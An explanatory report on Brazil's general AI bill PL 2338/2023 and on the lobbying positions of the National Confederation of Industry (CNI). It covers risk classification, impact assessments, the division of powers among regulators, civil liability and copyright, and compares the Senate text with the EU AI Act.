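# Brazil's National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and the AI bill PL 2338/2023

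## What is the CNI, and what would Brazil's AI bill require?

The Confederação Nacional da Indústria (CNI, National Confederation of Industry) is the national employers' body of Brazilian industry. It represents manufacturers, builders and mining companies before Congress on subjects from working hours to trade treaties. In 2026 it put Brazil's general bill on artificial intelligence, PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill), among its fifteen top priorities. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had not voted on it by late November 2026. The bill bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for a longer list of "high-risk" uses, and creates a network of regulators to enforce these rules. The CNI wants Brazil to have an AI law, but a narrower one than the Senate passed.

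### Whom the CNI represents

Brazilian companies in the same line of business join a *sindicato*, a word that covers employers' associations as well as trade unions. The sindicatos of a state form a federation, and the state federations form the CNI. According to the CNI's *Agenda Legislativa da Indústria 2026* (2026), this structure includes federations in the 26 states and the Federal District, about 1,350 sindicatos, and around a million companies with some 11.8 million workers. The federations also do their own work on the AI bill. For example, FIEMG (2025), the federation of Minas Gerais, wrote a guide to the Senate text for companies in its state.

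The CNI heads a group of institutions called the Sistema Indústria. SENAI, the national industrial apprenticeship service, trains workers and does applied research for companies. SESI, the industrial social service, runs schools and workplace health programmes. The smaller IEL (Instituto Euvaldo Lodi) offers management training and places interns. Federal decrees of the 1940s put SENAI and SESI under the CNI's direction, and a levy on industrial payrolls pays for both. The CNI therefore has an interest in public money for AI training and research, as well as in what the bill's rules would cost its members.

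Judging by the sectors the CNI covers, most of those members use AI but do not sell it. A typical factory might buy a camera system that spots defective parts, software that predicts when a machine will fail, or a tool that ranks job applicants. But a company that builds AI into the tractors or medical devices it sells is also a developer.

The bill assigns duties according to a company's role. As first introduced, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) defined a "supplier" as whoever develops an AI system to put it on the market or to use it in a service under its own name, and an "operator" as whoever uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit, except for personal, non-professional use. The Senate later changed the terms to "developer" and "deployer" (*aplicador*). A factory that runs purchased AI software is a deployer, so it has legal duties for a system it did not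 build.

### The Legislative Agenda

The CNI publishes its positions on pending bills each year in a book called the Legislative Agenda. The first came out in 1995, and the 2026 edition is the 31st. To select bills for the 2026 edition, CNI staff assessed 10,774 proposals in Congress during 2025 and marked 1,254 as relevant to industry. Of these, 648 went forward for analysis ahead of a national seminar, where 153 organisations (state federations, national sindicatos and sector associations) cast about 20,000 votes. That left 135 proposals for the CNI's board to decide on. The book covers 88 bills of general interest and 46 that concern single sectors.

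Fifteen of them make up the Pauta Mínima, or minimum agenda, the short list on which the CNI concentrates. The list includes the AI bill, along with the trade agreement between Mercosur and the European Union and a constitutional amendment to shorten the working week. The bill's rank therefore reflects a broad vote within organised industry. The vote totals are not broken down by bill, so they cannot show how strongly any one branch of industry feels about AI.

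Each entry describes the bill, states the CNI's position and gives a label. "Convergent" means that the CNI supports the bill, as with one that would modernise foreign trade law. "Convergent with reservation" means that the CNI likes the bill's purpose but wants parts of it changed. One example is PL 4133/2023, an industrial policy bill. The CNI praises its long-term approach but asks for industry to have more say in running the policy. "Divergent" means that the CNI opposes the proposal, as with the amendment on working hours. A reservation can concern one clause or the core of a bill, and only the text of the entry shows which.

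### From PL 21/2020 to the Chamber

The AI bill replaced an older and much lighter proposal, and it reached the Chamber after nearly five years of work in Congress.

- **2020–2021.** The Chamber drew up and passed PL 21/2020. In a 2024 report to the Senate, Senator Eduardo Gomes summarised its ten articles: a definition of AI, an objective, foundations and principles, and guidelines for public authorities that regulate the subject. It had no list of banned or high-risk uses.
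- **2022.** The president of the Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a commission of jurists to prepare a substitute text.
- **May 2023.** Pacheco introduced the jurists' draft as PL 2338/2023.
- **15 August 2023.** The Senate created a temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, to examine the jurists' work and related bills, as Gomes, its rapporteur, recorded. A rapporteur is the member who writes the report and the text that a committee votes on.
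- **5 December 2024.** The CTIA approved Gomes's rewritten version.
- **10 December 2024.** The full Senate passed it. According to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs*, this was a symbolic vote, without a count. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill's progress, lists four senators against. The same decision shelved PL 21/2020 and six other bills.
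- **17 March 2025.** The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber, which set up a special commission to examine it.

The Chamber's rapporteur is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a Progressistas deputy from Paraíba. He was still drafting his report in June 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). In July the vote was postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

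Little appears to have changed since the elections. Borges (2026), in *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*, reported that Ribeiro called regulation "the great challenge" at a conference in Brasília on 11 November. Ribeiro argued that traditional legislation cannot keep pace with the technology, so governance models need flexible mechanisms that allow frequent updates. Neither that report nor Lourenço's (2026) *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, published on 27 November, gives a date for a vote on the AI bill. The vote that Lourenço expected on 1 December was on another measure, which would give the competition authority more power over digital platforms.

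If the Chamber of Deputies amends the Senate text, the bill goes back to the Senate under article 65 of the Constitution. The senators then decide whether to accept the changes before the bill goes to the president of the Republic.

### What the Senate text requires

Article 1 of the bill exempts research, testing and development before a system enters the market or goes into service. For example, a company developing software to rank job applicants could experiment with a prototype without following the bill's rules, but the exemption would end once a shoe factory bought the product and started using it.

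Next come the bans on uses of "excessive risk". Pacheco's 2023 version had three:

- subliminal techniques that lead people to behave in ways harmful to their health or safety;
- systems that exploit the weaknesses of particular groups, such as children or people with disabilities, to the same effect;
- scoring of citizens by public authorities, on the basis of social behaviour or personality, to decide access to goods, services and public policies in an illegitimate or disproportionate way.

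That version allowed the police to use continuous remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public spaces only under a specific federal law and with a judge's permission. According to a Senado Federal committee report, the CTIA moved real-time identification of this kind into the excessive-risk class. The Senate text bans it, with exceptions for criminal investigation and similar purposes. The text also bans autonomous weapons, systems that help to produce child sexual abuse material, and systems that judge from personality or past behaviour whether someone is likely to commit a crime, but none of these restrictions affects factories.

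Pacheco's bill listed fourteen high-risk uses of AI, and the Senate text keeps most of them, often with added conditions. They include safety devices in infrastructure such as water and electricity networks, access to education, recruitment and the management of workers, eligibility for essential services, emergency response, the courts, self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis, policing and border control. Classification depends on how a system is used, so the list covers software that ranks job applicants but not a camera that checks shoes for badly glued soles.

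Regulators can add uses to the list without a new law. Pacheco's bill would have let the regulator add a use that met at least one of nine criteria, including large scale, harm that is hard to reverse, effects on a vulnerable group, past damage by a similar system, and a lack of transparency that makes a system hard to supervise. Under a later draft by Gomes, quoted by Brasil de Fato, regulators would weigh the likelihood and severity of harm. The Senate text keeps a list of criteria. According to the CNI, regulators must also hold consultations and carry out a regulatory impact analysis before adding a use.

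Companies find out which class an AI system belongs to through a preliminary assessment. Article 13 of Pacheco's bill required one for every system before it reached the market. The supplier had to keep a record even when the result was "not high-risk", and the regulator could reclassify the system and punish a fraudulent, incomplete or untrue assessment. The Senate text makes the assessment optional, though skipping it does not make a system low-risk. Companies that do it earn regulatory incentives, and the authority for a company's sector can still demand an assessment or ask to see the information in it. Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, wants the assessment to be compulsory again. It argues that this would not hold up innovation, because article 1 already exempts work done before a product's release.

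For high-risk systems, the bill divides governance duties between developers and deployers. The CNI lists documentation, record-keeping, safety tests and measures to prevent bias. In the example, the software company would test whether the ranking disadvantages groups such as women or older applicants. The factory would have to document how it uses the tool and monitor the results. People affected by a high-risk system, such as the applicants, can ask for an explanation, contest the decision and request human review. Pacheco's bill gave companies fifteen days to explain, with one extension of the same length.

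A high-risk system also needs an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of how the system may affect people's rights and how the company will limit the harm. The jurists' draft already divided this work into stages of preparation, risk identification, mitigation and monitoring, and provided for the assessments to be public.

The CNI's 2026 Agenda calls this algorithmic assessment an *Avaliação de Impacto Regulatório* (regulatory impact assessment, or AIR), which appears to be a slip. In Brazilian administrative law, an AIR is a public agency's study of a rule it plans to issue, and the bill uses "regulatory impact analysis" in that sense for additions to the high-risk list. The algorithmic assessment is a duty of companies and concerns a particular AI system. Someone who knew the bill only from the Agenda could think this duty falls on government.

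The bill sets governance measures for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and for general-purpose systems, which serve many tasks. It offers simpler rules for open-source systems, innovation in production, and the priorities of industrial and science policy. It also allows companies to form associations to regulate themselves and spread good practice.

The SIA, the national system for AI regulation and governance, would enforce the bill. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate the system and issue general rules. Agencies that already oversee a sector would keep the power to regulate, inspect and punish within it, so the health regulator Anvisa would deal with AI in medical devices. The ANPD would also have residual competence. A clause quoted by Brasil de Fato gives it full powers over economic activities that have no regulator of their own,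 which seems to include much of manufacturing. Shoemaking has no such regulator, so a shoe factory would probably answer to the ANPD for its recruitment software.

The bill's copyright chapter would require developers to disclose which protected works they used to train their AI systems. Rights holders could forbid the use of their works in AI development and would be entitled to payment from developers. A group of well-known artists who supported this part of the bill came to the Senate for the votes, Brasil de Fato reported in *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The obligations apply to whoever trains a model, so a manufacturer that only runs a finished product would be affected, if at all, through the product's price.

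A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to R$50 million or 2% of turnover, according to *Approval of the Artifcial Intelligence Bill by the Brazilian Senate*, Marcasur's reprint of a note by the law firm Dannemann Siemsen. Two percent is R$50 million for a company with R$2.5 billion in yearly turnover, and R$2 million for a shoe factory with R$100 million. Under the bill's civil liability rules, people harmed by an AI system can also claim damages, separately from any fine.

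## Which AI systems does the CNI want the law to cover, and with what duties?

The CNI wants the law to regulate only excessive-risk and high-risk uses of AI. Jefferson Gomes, the technology and innovation director of SENAI, made the CNI's case in the Senate on 1 July 2024, and the CNI lawyer Christina Aires did so on 4 September. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) for July and Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) for September record their testimony verbatim. Rodrigo Pastl Pontes, an engineer on the CNI's staff, presented the argument to the Chamber in August 2025 with the slides *Considerações Competitividade e Ecossistema* (2025). Gomes and Aires criticized drafts that the Senate later changed, so some of their complaints no longer apply to the bill.

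### Factory software that affects nobody

The bill defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from data how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or content that can influence its surroundings. A program that adjusts a furnace's temperature from sensor readings fits this definition. Aires told the senators that such software is already common in industry. Much of it runs machine to machine, without using personal data or interacting with people, and she argued that extra duties would make Brazilian companies less competitive without protecting anyone. In a slide presentation, Pastl Pontes asks Congress to exclude low-risk and medium-risk applications from the law entirely.

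Jefferson Gomes also argued that Brazil will struggle to make AI chips and does not develop the leading applications, so its industry gains from AI by adopting it early. Rules that slow adoption, he said, would weaken the one advantage it has. He claimed that the bill would block a whole portfolio of research projects for manufacturers, and he praised self-driving tractors developed in Brazil. But high-risk uses remain legal under the bill. The Senate's list of high-risk uses includes autonomous vehicles only in public spaces, and only when they could seriously endanger people, so it does not cover a tractor in a private field.

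According to CGI.br, the committee of government, business, academic and civil society members that steers Brazil's internet policy, the bill already imposes few duties on ordinary systems. If a system is not high-risk, generative or general-purpose, the company must tell people that they are dealing with AI, protect their data and avoid discrimination. CGI.br notes that other laws already contain these rights. The duty to inform would require nothing for a system such as a furnace controller, because there is nobody to inform.

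That summary leaves out two articles in the text that the Senate rapporteur put to the CTIA in December 2024, which Gomes's *Complementação de Voto* sets out in full. Article 17 makes every company that develops, distributes or deploys AI responsible for the security of its systems. Article 42 requires these companies to report serious incidents, including grave damage to property, whatever the system's risk class. If the furnace controller failed and set fire to the plant, the company would have to notify a regulator. The CNI is right that the law would cover low-risk software, but these duties are far lighter than the burden Aires described.

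The Senate text has no exemption for machine-to-machine systems, and one would be hard to word. An exemption based only on the lack of human contact would also cover dangerous systems. Software that controls the flow in a water network, for example, may never process personal data but can still injure people when it fails, which is presumably why safety devices in such networks are on the high-risk list. Aires was speaking of systems that have no human contact and pose no risk.

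### Research and testing

The 2024 drafts covered the conception and development of AI as well as its use. Aires quoted the CNI's innovation director complaining about the prospect of programming with a regulator sitting alongside. Aires asked the Senate to exempt all systems before they enter the market, not only those built for research, since companies also experiment when they develop ordinary products. The lawyer Luis Fernando Prado agreed at the same hearing, saying that the law should not punish companies for errors found in tests, because tests exist to find them.

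The Senate text grants most of this through the exemption in article 1. Tests in real conditions still fall under the law, as they do in the European Union. Developers of high-risk systems must also keep a record of the governance measures they took during development, so some paperwork starts while the exemption still applies. Senator Gomes rejected an amendment to widen the exemption because he considered it broad enough already.

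Eight months after the Senate vote, Pastl Pontes's first criticism of the bill was still that it regulates AI from conception and development onwards. This described the earlier drafts fairly, but the Senate text regulates those stages only through its rules on real-world tests, record-keeping and banned uses, which nobody may develop. The coalition of digital rights groups accepts the exemption for other development work.

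### The high-risk list

Aires accepted that duties should rise with risk, but said that the developers the CNI consulted could not tell which risk category their products fell into. If Congress was going to use lists, she wanted them to be exhaustive. She also wanted the law to name uses that are *not* high-risk, as article 6 of the EU's AI Act does. At the July hearing, the lawyer Patricia Peck had said that uncertainty is expensive because investments in AI take years to pay off, and a regulator that reclassifies a system can impose new controls, or even a ban, after a company has spent the money.

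Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025) argues for an open list because the technology changes quickly. The coalition also wants credit scoring and large-scale content recommendation restored to the list. CGI.br also supports an open list, but with conditions that meet some of industry's concerns: criteria fixed in law, an express technical justification for each addition, and reasonable time to adapt.

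Senator Gomes kept the list open, partly for industry's sake. He argued that under a closed list, a company with an unforeseen risky use would have no duties, while its competitors with listed uses would. How much an open list helps depends on how quickly regulators can add uses to it.

The Senate text came somewhat closer to the CNI's position on certainty. A use is not high-risk if the AI performs a narrow procedural task, or serves as an intermediate technology that does not influence the outcome. Sector regulators must publish lists of uses that are and are not high-risk, hear the affected industries before adding new uses, and provide a transition period. Mateus Costa-Ribeiro, the founder of an AI startup, had complained in July that reaching many people was enough to make any model high-risk. The December criteria no longer include scale on its own. The CNI did not get a closed list,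 and the negative lists it was promised will come from regulators rather than appear in the law itself.

### Amendment 1

Senator Marcos Pontes, the vice-president of the CTIA, proposed replacing fixed lists with scores. Pontes, who spent three decades investigating and preventing accidents, took the method from civil aviation. His Amendment 1 was a short text of principles with a table attached. The table rates the probability and impact of harm in each scenario, each from 1 to 5, and has columns for contributing factors. A committee of regulators, companies, researchers and civil society would revise the table periodically.

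In a hypothetical example, software that often misreads the labels on boxes might score 5 for probability and 1 for impact, because each mistake wastes a minute. Software that steers a forklift might score 1 for probability and 5 for impact. A company would classify its own system and be ready to defend the result in an audit. Pontes stressed that scores could also fall, so a use that is high-risk now might be low-risk later.

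This suited the CNI because machine-to-machine software would tend to score low, manufacturers would have a say in the table, and the duties in the law itself would stay general. Aires called the general duties very interesting, and Jefferson Gomes told Pontes that the CNI agreed with everything he had said. But Pontes also said that deciding in advance what is high-risk does not work, while Aires asked for exhaustive lists. Her request seems to have been a fallback in case the Senate insisted on lists.

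Scores would not remove the uncertainty either, because two honest assessors could easily disagree on whether a recruitment tool deserves a 2 or a 4. Aviation has decades of accident reports from which to estimate probabilities, but there is no comparable record for harms such as unfair rejections by recruitment software.

Senator Gomes accepted Amendment 1 in part. His text has no table, but articles 14 and 15 now require regulators to weigh the probability and severity of harm. Speaking in July for the business group Movimento Brasil Competitivo, Ana Bialer welcomed this as an improvement because the earlier version included neither factor.

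### Two kinds of assessment

The preliminary assessment drew the most practical complaints. According to Prado, the September 2024 draft required both the developer and the deployer of every system to do one and keep the document for five years. He said companies would need a department just for this, since almost all software will soon contain some AI. Costa-Ribeiro gave the example of a model that tells cats from dogs, which would also have needed an assessment. Aires proposed requiring assessments only when the risk class is in doubt.

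The Senate went further than she had asked by letting even companies in doubt skip the assessment. Senator Gomes described this as a move from obligation to good practice, made out of respect for economic freedom. A researcher quoted by Brasil de Fato objected that too much had moved from rules to good practice, when many cases of harm call for firmer governance.

CGI.br objects that making the assessment optional undermines the whole design. A risk-based law makes companies responsible for managing their own risks, and a company that never checks its risk class cannot know which duties it has. CGI.br would make the assessment compulsory but simple: companies would compare the system with the legal lists, with lighter versions for smaller companies and low-impact systems. This seems the stronger argument. The proposal does not require a five-year file on every program, and the cat-and-dog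 model would pass the assessment in minutes.

A European rule comes close to what Aires first proposed. CGI.br points out that a provider whose system is on the EU's high-risk list but who considers it harmless must document that judgement before putting the system on the market. This requirement doesn't apply to systems that aren't on the list.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede would simplify the preliminary assessment for small companies, but not the duties that follow if the system turns out to be high-risk. It argues that if those duties were simplified too, large groups could leave risky development to startups and buy them afterwards.

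The algorithmic impact assessment is a heavier duty. Pastl Pontes asks Congress in the slides to reduce it, but doesn't specify which parts to cut. Prado objected to publishing the assessment's conclusions because they might show attackers where a system is weak. CGI.br wants to keep the bill's transparency duties, which it says help uncover bias.

Senator Gomes accepted parts of ten amendments to remove what he called excessive requirements, but the duty itself remained. Companies must update the study periodically, but can leave trade secrets out of the published conclusions. They can combine the study with the impact report that data protection law may already require, and sector regulators can relax the rules for particular cases.

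### Precaution as a principle

Article 3 of the bill lists prevention, precaution and mitigation of harm among the principles for developing and using AI. Pastl Pontes says precaution and prevention were improperly imported from environmental law. He would replace generic principles with ones specific to AI, in line with the OECD's principles and with articles 218 and 219 of the Constitution, which cover science and innovation.

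In environmental law, prevention deals with harm that science can foresee, while precaution lets the state act against serious harm that is still uncertain. The slides do not explain the danger for industry. Presumably the CNI fears that a judge or regulator could invoke precaution to stop a system that has hurt nobody, which is possible when a law leaves so much detail to later rules. The objection to prevention is harder to understand, since factory safety depends on it. CGI.br defines risk as always concerning harm in an uncertain future, so under that definition any law about risk has to act before the harm is certain. The Senate kept both principles.

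### A drowsiness camera in a mining truck

Pastl Pontes's slides begin with a picture from a study of drowsiness detection, followed by one of a mining truck. The slides do not cover how the bill would classify a drowsiness detection system, so what follows is this report's own interpretation, based on the wording of the CTIA's December 2024 text.

Suppose a mining company buys a camera that monitors a driver's eyes and sounds an alarm in the cab when they stay closed too long. The manufacturer could train and test the software in its laboratory without following the bill's rules, but this exemption would not cover a trial on a real shift, which would count as testing in real conditions. The camera is not a banned use, because it identifies nobody and a truck's cab is not a public space.

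Three items on the high-risk list come close:

- **Autonomous vehicles.** This does not apply, because the truck has a driver and works on a private site.
- **Emotion recognition.** Drowsiness is a physical state and not an emotion, so this probably does not apply either. The EU's AI Act says in its preamble that systems for detecting fatigue in professional drivers are not emotion recognition. The Brazilian text does not settle the point.
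- **Management of workers.** The list includes systems that evaluate the performance and behaviour of employees. An alarm that only wakes the driver hardly does that. But if the system logs each alarm and a supervisor uses the log to decide on bonuses or dismissals, it almost certainly does.

The same camera can therefore be high-risk in one mine and not in another. With the alarm alone, the company would have to tell drivers about the AI, protect their images and correct any unlawful bias, for example if the camera worked less well on some faces. With the log, the company would also need documentation, reliability tests and an impact assessment, and a driver could demand an explanation and a human review. A company that thought its system was wrongly classified as high-risk could petition the regulator, but it would have to attach a preliminary assessment, which is otherwise optional.

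Under the CNI's proposal, the machine-to-machine exemption would not apply, because the camera films a person. The alarm-only version would count as low-risk, so the law would not cover it. Its drivers would keep their rights under data protection and labour law but lose those in the AI bill. A negative list could settle this in one line, which would benefit the mine. The version with the log would stay high-risk, since neither Aires nor Pastl Pontes asked to remove worker management from the high-risk list. Its impact assessment would be lighter. Its other duties might be too if the camera came built into the truck, because the slides include a request for flexibility for AI inside products that other rules already regulate. However, Aires's rule on doubtful cases would require the mine to carry out a preliminary assessment that the Senate text leaves optional.

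### Is the bill stricter than the EU's AI Act?

Jefferson Gomes ended his testimony with a map of 37 countries that were working on AI rules, and said that Brazil was by far the most restrictive. The transcript does not reproduce the map, and he did not name the countries or say how restrictiveness was measured, so the ranking is impossible to check. If the map included the EU, his claim implies that Brazil's bill was stricter than the AI Act, which several witnesses described as one of the strictest laws in the world.

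Some provisions of the 2024 drafts were stricter, notably those that covered testing and required every system to be assessed. The Senate then removed or softened both. The table compares the remaining provisions with the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

| | Senate text | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Exempt, except in real conditions | Exempt, except in real conditions |
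| Check that a use is not high-risk | Optional | Compulsory for uses on the list |
| Impact assessment on rights | All high-risk systems | Mainly public bodies, providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers |
| New high-risk uses | Regulators can add them, on any of eleven criteria | The European Commission can add them, within eight listed areas |
| Exceptions to the list | Two | Four |
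| Emotion recognition at work | High-risk | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| AI safety parts in products such as lifts | Not on the list | High-risk if the product needs outside assessment |
| Reports of serious incidents | All companies in the AI chain | Mainly providers of high-risk systems |
| Highest fine | R$50 million or 2% of turnover | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

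Brazil is stricter on impact assessments, incident reports and how easily the list can grow, while the EU is stricter on bans, fines and AI in regulated products, which is important for manufacturers. The description "by far the most restrictive" was an exaggeration with some basis when applied to the July 2024 draft, but it does not fit the Senate text.

The EU's timetable complicates the comparison. Duties for listed high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The delay would give European companies more time but would not remove the duties.

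Rodrigo Scotti, who chairs the board of the Brazilian AI association Abria, told the July hearing that the European law contains 39 obligations and the Brazilian text at least 69. He credited the figures to ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, but did not explain how the institute had counted them. ITS Rio (2024) made a broader criticism in a technical note on the draft, asking senators to reorganise the text around separate themes, including competitiveness as well as risk. Its director, Ronaldo Lemos, told the September hearing that the bill copied the European model and dealt almost entirely with risk, but he did not use the figures.

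Even if the count was accurate, it applies to a draft from before the Senate made the preliminary assessment optional. It also doesn't measure how demanding each obligation is. A notice that tells customers they are talking to a machine counts as one obligation, and so does an impact assessment that a company must keep up to date for years. The AI Act has 113 articles and 13 annexes, and splitting its clauses more finely would produce far more than 39 duties. Senator Pontes nevertheless repeated the figure as soon as Scotti had finished, and rounded the difference up to double.

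## What does the CNI want on regulators, liability, copyright and industrial policy?

The CNI has a detailed position on who should enforce the AI law and a fairly specific one on copyright. It has published only a few phrases on damages, and it has never explained in detail how the bill would work against Brazil's industrial policy.

### Regulators

The CNI wants the SIA's central authority only to coordinate, without the rule-making and residual powers that the Senate text gives the ANPD. Christina Aires explained why at the hearing of 4 September 2024, recorded in Senado Federal's *22ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). She invoked a "principle of speciality", under which the authority that knows a matter best should regulate it when several could. She said a single regulator for the whole economy would lack the staff and the money.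 She also warned that different bodies could impose different rules on companies with the same product, which would distort competition.

That warning applies at least as much to her own proposal. If sector agencies decide, a company that sells the same fault-prediction software to a maker of hospital scanners and to a power company may face separate requirements from the health and electricity regulators. General rules from a central authority would reduce that risk, but Pastl Pontes asked the Chamber in August 2025 to let sector rules prevail over them.

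Another difficulty is that much of manufacturing has no sector regulator. Aires suggested that the agency with the most expertise could also oversee unregulated sectors, but she did not say which agency would cover an industry such as shoemaking. If the ANPD only coordinated, Congress would have to assign another body, such as the labour ministry, to inspect a shoe factory's recruitment software.

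In its submission to the Senate committee, *PL 2338* (2024), the ANPD had asked for a leading role, arguing that data protection is already part of both public and private life. Its experience in that field would help with regulating recruitment software, but not much with a furnace controller that processes no personal data. In its *Nota pública sobre PL 2.338/2023 e regulação de sistemas de IA*, CGI.br supports the ANPD as coordinator on the condition that the SIA respects the legal powers of existing agencies. Even Senator Pontes, whose Amendment 1 the CNI had praised, wanted the ANPD to coordinate. He told the July hearing, recorded in Senado Federal's *17ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), that the agency already had a council similar to the one he was proposing.

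The CNI got much of what it wanted on regulators. Its 2026 Agenda lists wider powers for sector authorities among the Senate's improvements and calls the text less centralised than the original. But the ANPD kept its residual powers, and the government has since proposed the same arrangement in its own bill, PL 6237/2025.

The government introduced the second bill to avoid a constitutional problem, according to CGI.br's *Nota Técnica sobre o PL 6.237/2025*. Only the president can propose laws that give new duties to federal executive bodies, so a court could strike down an SIA that began in a senator's bill. The second bill reached the Chamber on 8 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance* (2025). Its version of the SIA consists of a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence, the ANPD,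 two committees of experts and civil society representatives, and other public bodies.

A clause of PL 6237/2025, quoted by CGI.br, gives the ANPD full power to make rules, inspect and punish where no sector regulator exists. So under both bills, the ANPD would regulate manufacturers that have no sector regulator. The ANPD has become a regulatory agency since the Senate vote, according to *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2025) from the IAB, the Brazilian bar institute. The CNI's 2026 entry on the AI bill does not mention PL 6237/2025.

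### Penalties and self-regulation

The CNI also fears that two authorities will punish a company for the same conduct. For example, if an AI medical device exposed patients' images, the health regulator Anvisa might fine the manufacturer under the AI law and the ANPD might fine it under data protection law. The 2026 Agenda asks Congress to forbid overlapping sanctions, guarantee a second level of appeal, and let companies correct a breach after a warning.

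The CNI doesn't say whether its ban on double punishment would cover the manufacturer in the example, which has broken two laws with different purposes. The ban is easier to defend when two agencies apply the same rule to the same facts. The request for a warning has a similar gap, because a warning suits a company that has filed a document late but can't prevent an injury that a faulty system has already caused.

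Aires wanted to leave much of the detail to what she called regulated self-regulation, in which the law would set general duties and companies would work out the specifics with the regulator, adjusting them as the technology changed. She argued that a statute cannot settle these specifics because the right precautions depend on the use, the type of system and the size of the company. According to Senado Federal, when a member of the public asked how self-regulation would guarantee ethical conduct, Aires answered that closer contact would help regulators combat abuse. She did not say what would happen if companies and regulators disagreed, or how smaller firms and affected workers would be heard.

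The Senate text allows voluntary associations, which are looser than the continuous exchange Aires described but still let industry take part in the SIA, whose members, according to Brasil de Fato, include self-regulatory bodies, state bodies and experts. Senator Laércio Oliveira's Amendment 150 would have involved industry more directly. According to Gomes's summary for the committee, it would have given three seats in the SIA to employers' confederations, of which the CNI is one.

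### Civil liability

Pacheco's 2023 bill made liability depend on risk. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems faced strict liability, meaning they had to pay for their share of the damage even if they had done nothing wrong. For all other systems, the bill presumed that the company was at fault unless it proved otherwise.

Idec (2024), a consumer association, thought this did not go far enough. Commenting in May 2024 on a draft with the same scheme, it asked for strict and joint liability for every AI system. Under joint liability, a victim can claim the full sum from any company in the chain, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. Idec argued that a failure may come from poor data, weak security or the way a model learned, and that outsiders can rarely tell which. Even with the burden of proof reversed, a victim would face a long dispute with the only people who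 understand the system. Companies that expected to win such disputes would have less reason to monitor their products.

Idec added that Brazilian law already favours strict liability. The Consumer Defence Code makes suppliers strictly and jointly liable for unsafe products, the Civil Code imposes strict liability for inherently risky activities, and the Constitution does the same for public bodies. Idec therefore considered a fault-based rule for government AI unconstitutional.

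The Senate dropped the special liability scheme. Its text leaves consumer cases to the Consumer Defence Code and most others to the Civil Code, and requires courts to consider how autonomous and risky the system was. Judges must reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. Consumers therefore keep the protection of strict liability, but the Senate did not extend it to everyone else.

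If the shoe factory's software rejected a job applicant because of her age, consumer law probably would not help her against the factory, because she is not its customer. The 2023 bill classed recruitment software as high-risk, so she would not have needed to prove fault. Under Idec's rule, she could also have claimed full compensation from either the factory or the software company. Under the Senate text, her claim would usually depend on fault, probably with the burden of proof reversed, unless a court decided that the activity was inherently risky.

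For the CNI, Pastl Pontes asks for responsibilities that depend on each company's role in the AI value chain, without disproportionate demands on small firms. The Portuguese word *responsabilidades* can mean liability for damages, but his slides deal mostly with regulatory duties. Aires did not discuss damages at the September hearing, and the 2026 entry on the AI bill does not mention them. The CNI does not appear to have published a fuller position on liability.

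If the CNI does mean damages, its rule is close to the 2023 bill's proportional shares and incompatible with joint liability. It would protect the factory from paying for a defect in software it had bought. But the applicant would have to find out whether the bias came from the developer's training data or the factory's settings, and she might not recover all of her loss if the developer had gone bankrupt.

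The CNI's view of fault is clearer from its opposition to PL 4/2025, another Pacheco bill, which would change more than 900 articles of the Civil Code. The 2026 Agenda labels the bill "divergent". The CNI objects, among other things, that it would make fault less central to civil liability, base compensation on the degree of risk, and let judges award extra damages as a deterrent, up to four times the compensation for the harm itself. The CNI expects excessive awards and a new wave of lawsuits.

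This suggests that the CNI would also resist Idec's proposal, although it could oppose a general reform and still accept strict liability for the riskiest AI systems. The Senate text of the AI bill leaves most AI cases to the Civil Code, so PL 4/2025 could make companies liable without fault more often even if the AI bill stayed the same. That gives the CNI a reason to care about the reform beyond its stated complaint that the reform duplicates the debate on AI.

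### Copyright

The Senate text's copyright chapter sets duties to disclose the works used, respect rights holders' refusals and pay them. It has an exception for research, teaching and cultural institutions that mine works without a commercial purpose. The chapter mainly concerns models trained on text, images, music or other creative work, since a company that trains a model on sensor readings from its own furnaces has nothing to license.

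Pastl Pontes warned that these restrictions could make a national AI industry unviable and leave Brazil more dependent on foreign systems. At the September hearing, Prado had argued that models trained on more material are safer and more reliable, and that search engines might never have developed under copyright rules this strict. Aires said she agreed with everything the earlier speakers had said, but did not discuss copyright herself.

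A group of business associations made the economic case in Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024), a letter to the committee two days before its vote. The CNI did not sign it. The associations wrote that requiring payment and disclosure would make commercial training in Brazil impossible in practice, leaving companies with fewer models suited to Brazilian Portuguese and local conditions. They noted that Japan and Singapore broadly permit training, while the EU lets owners opt out. They asked the Senate to delete the chapter or adopt an opt-out.

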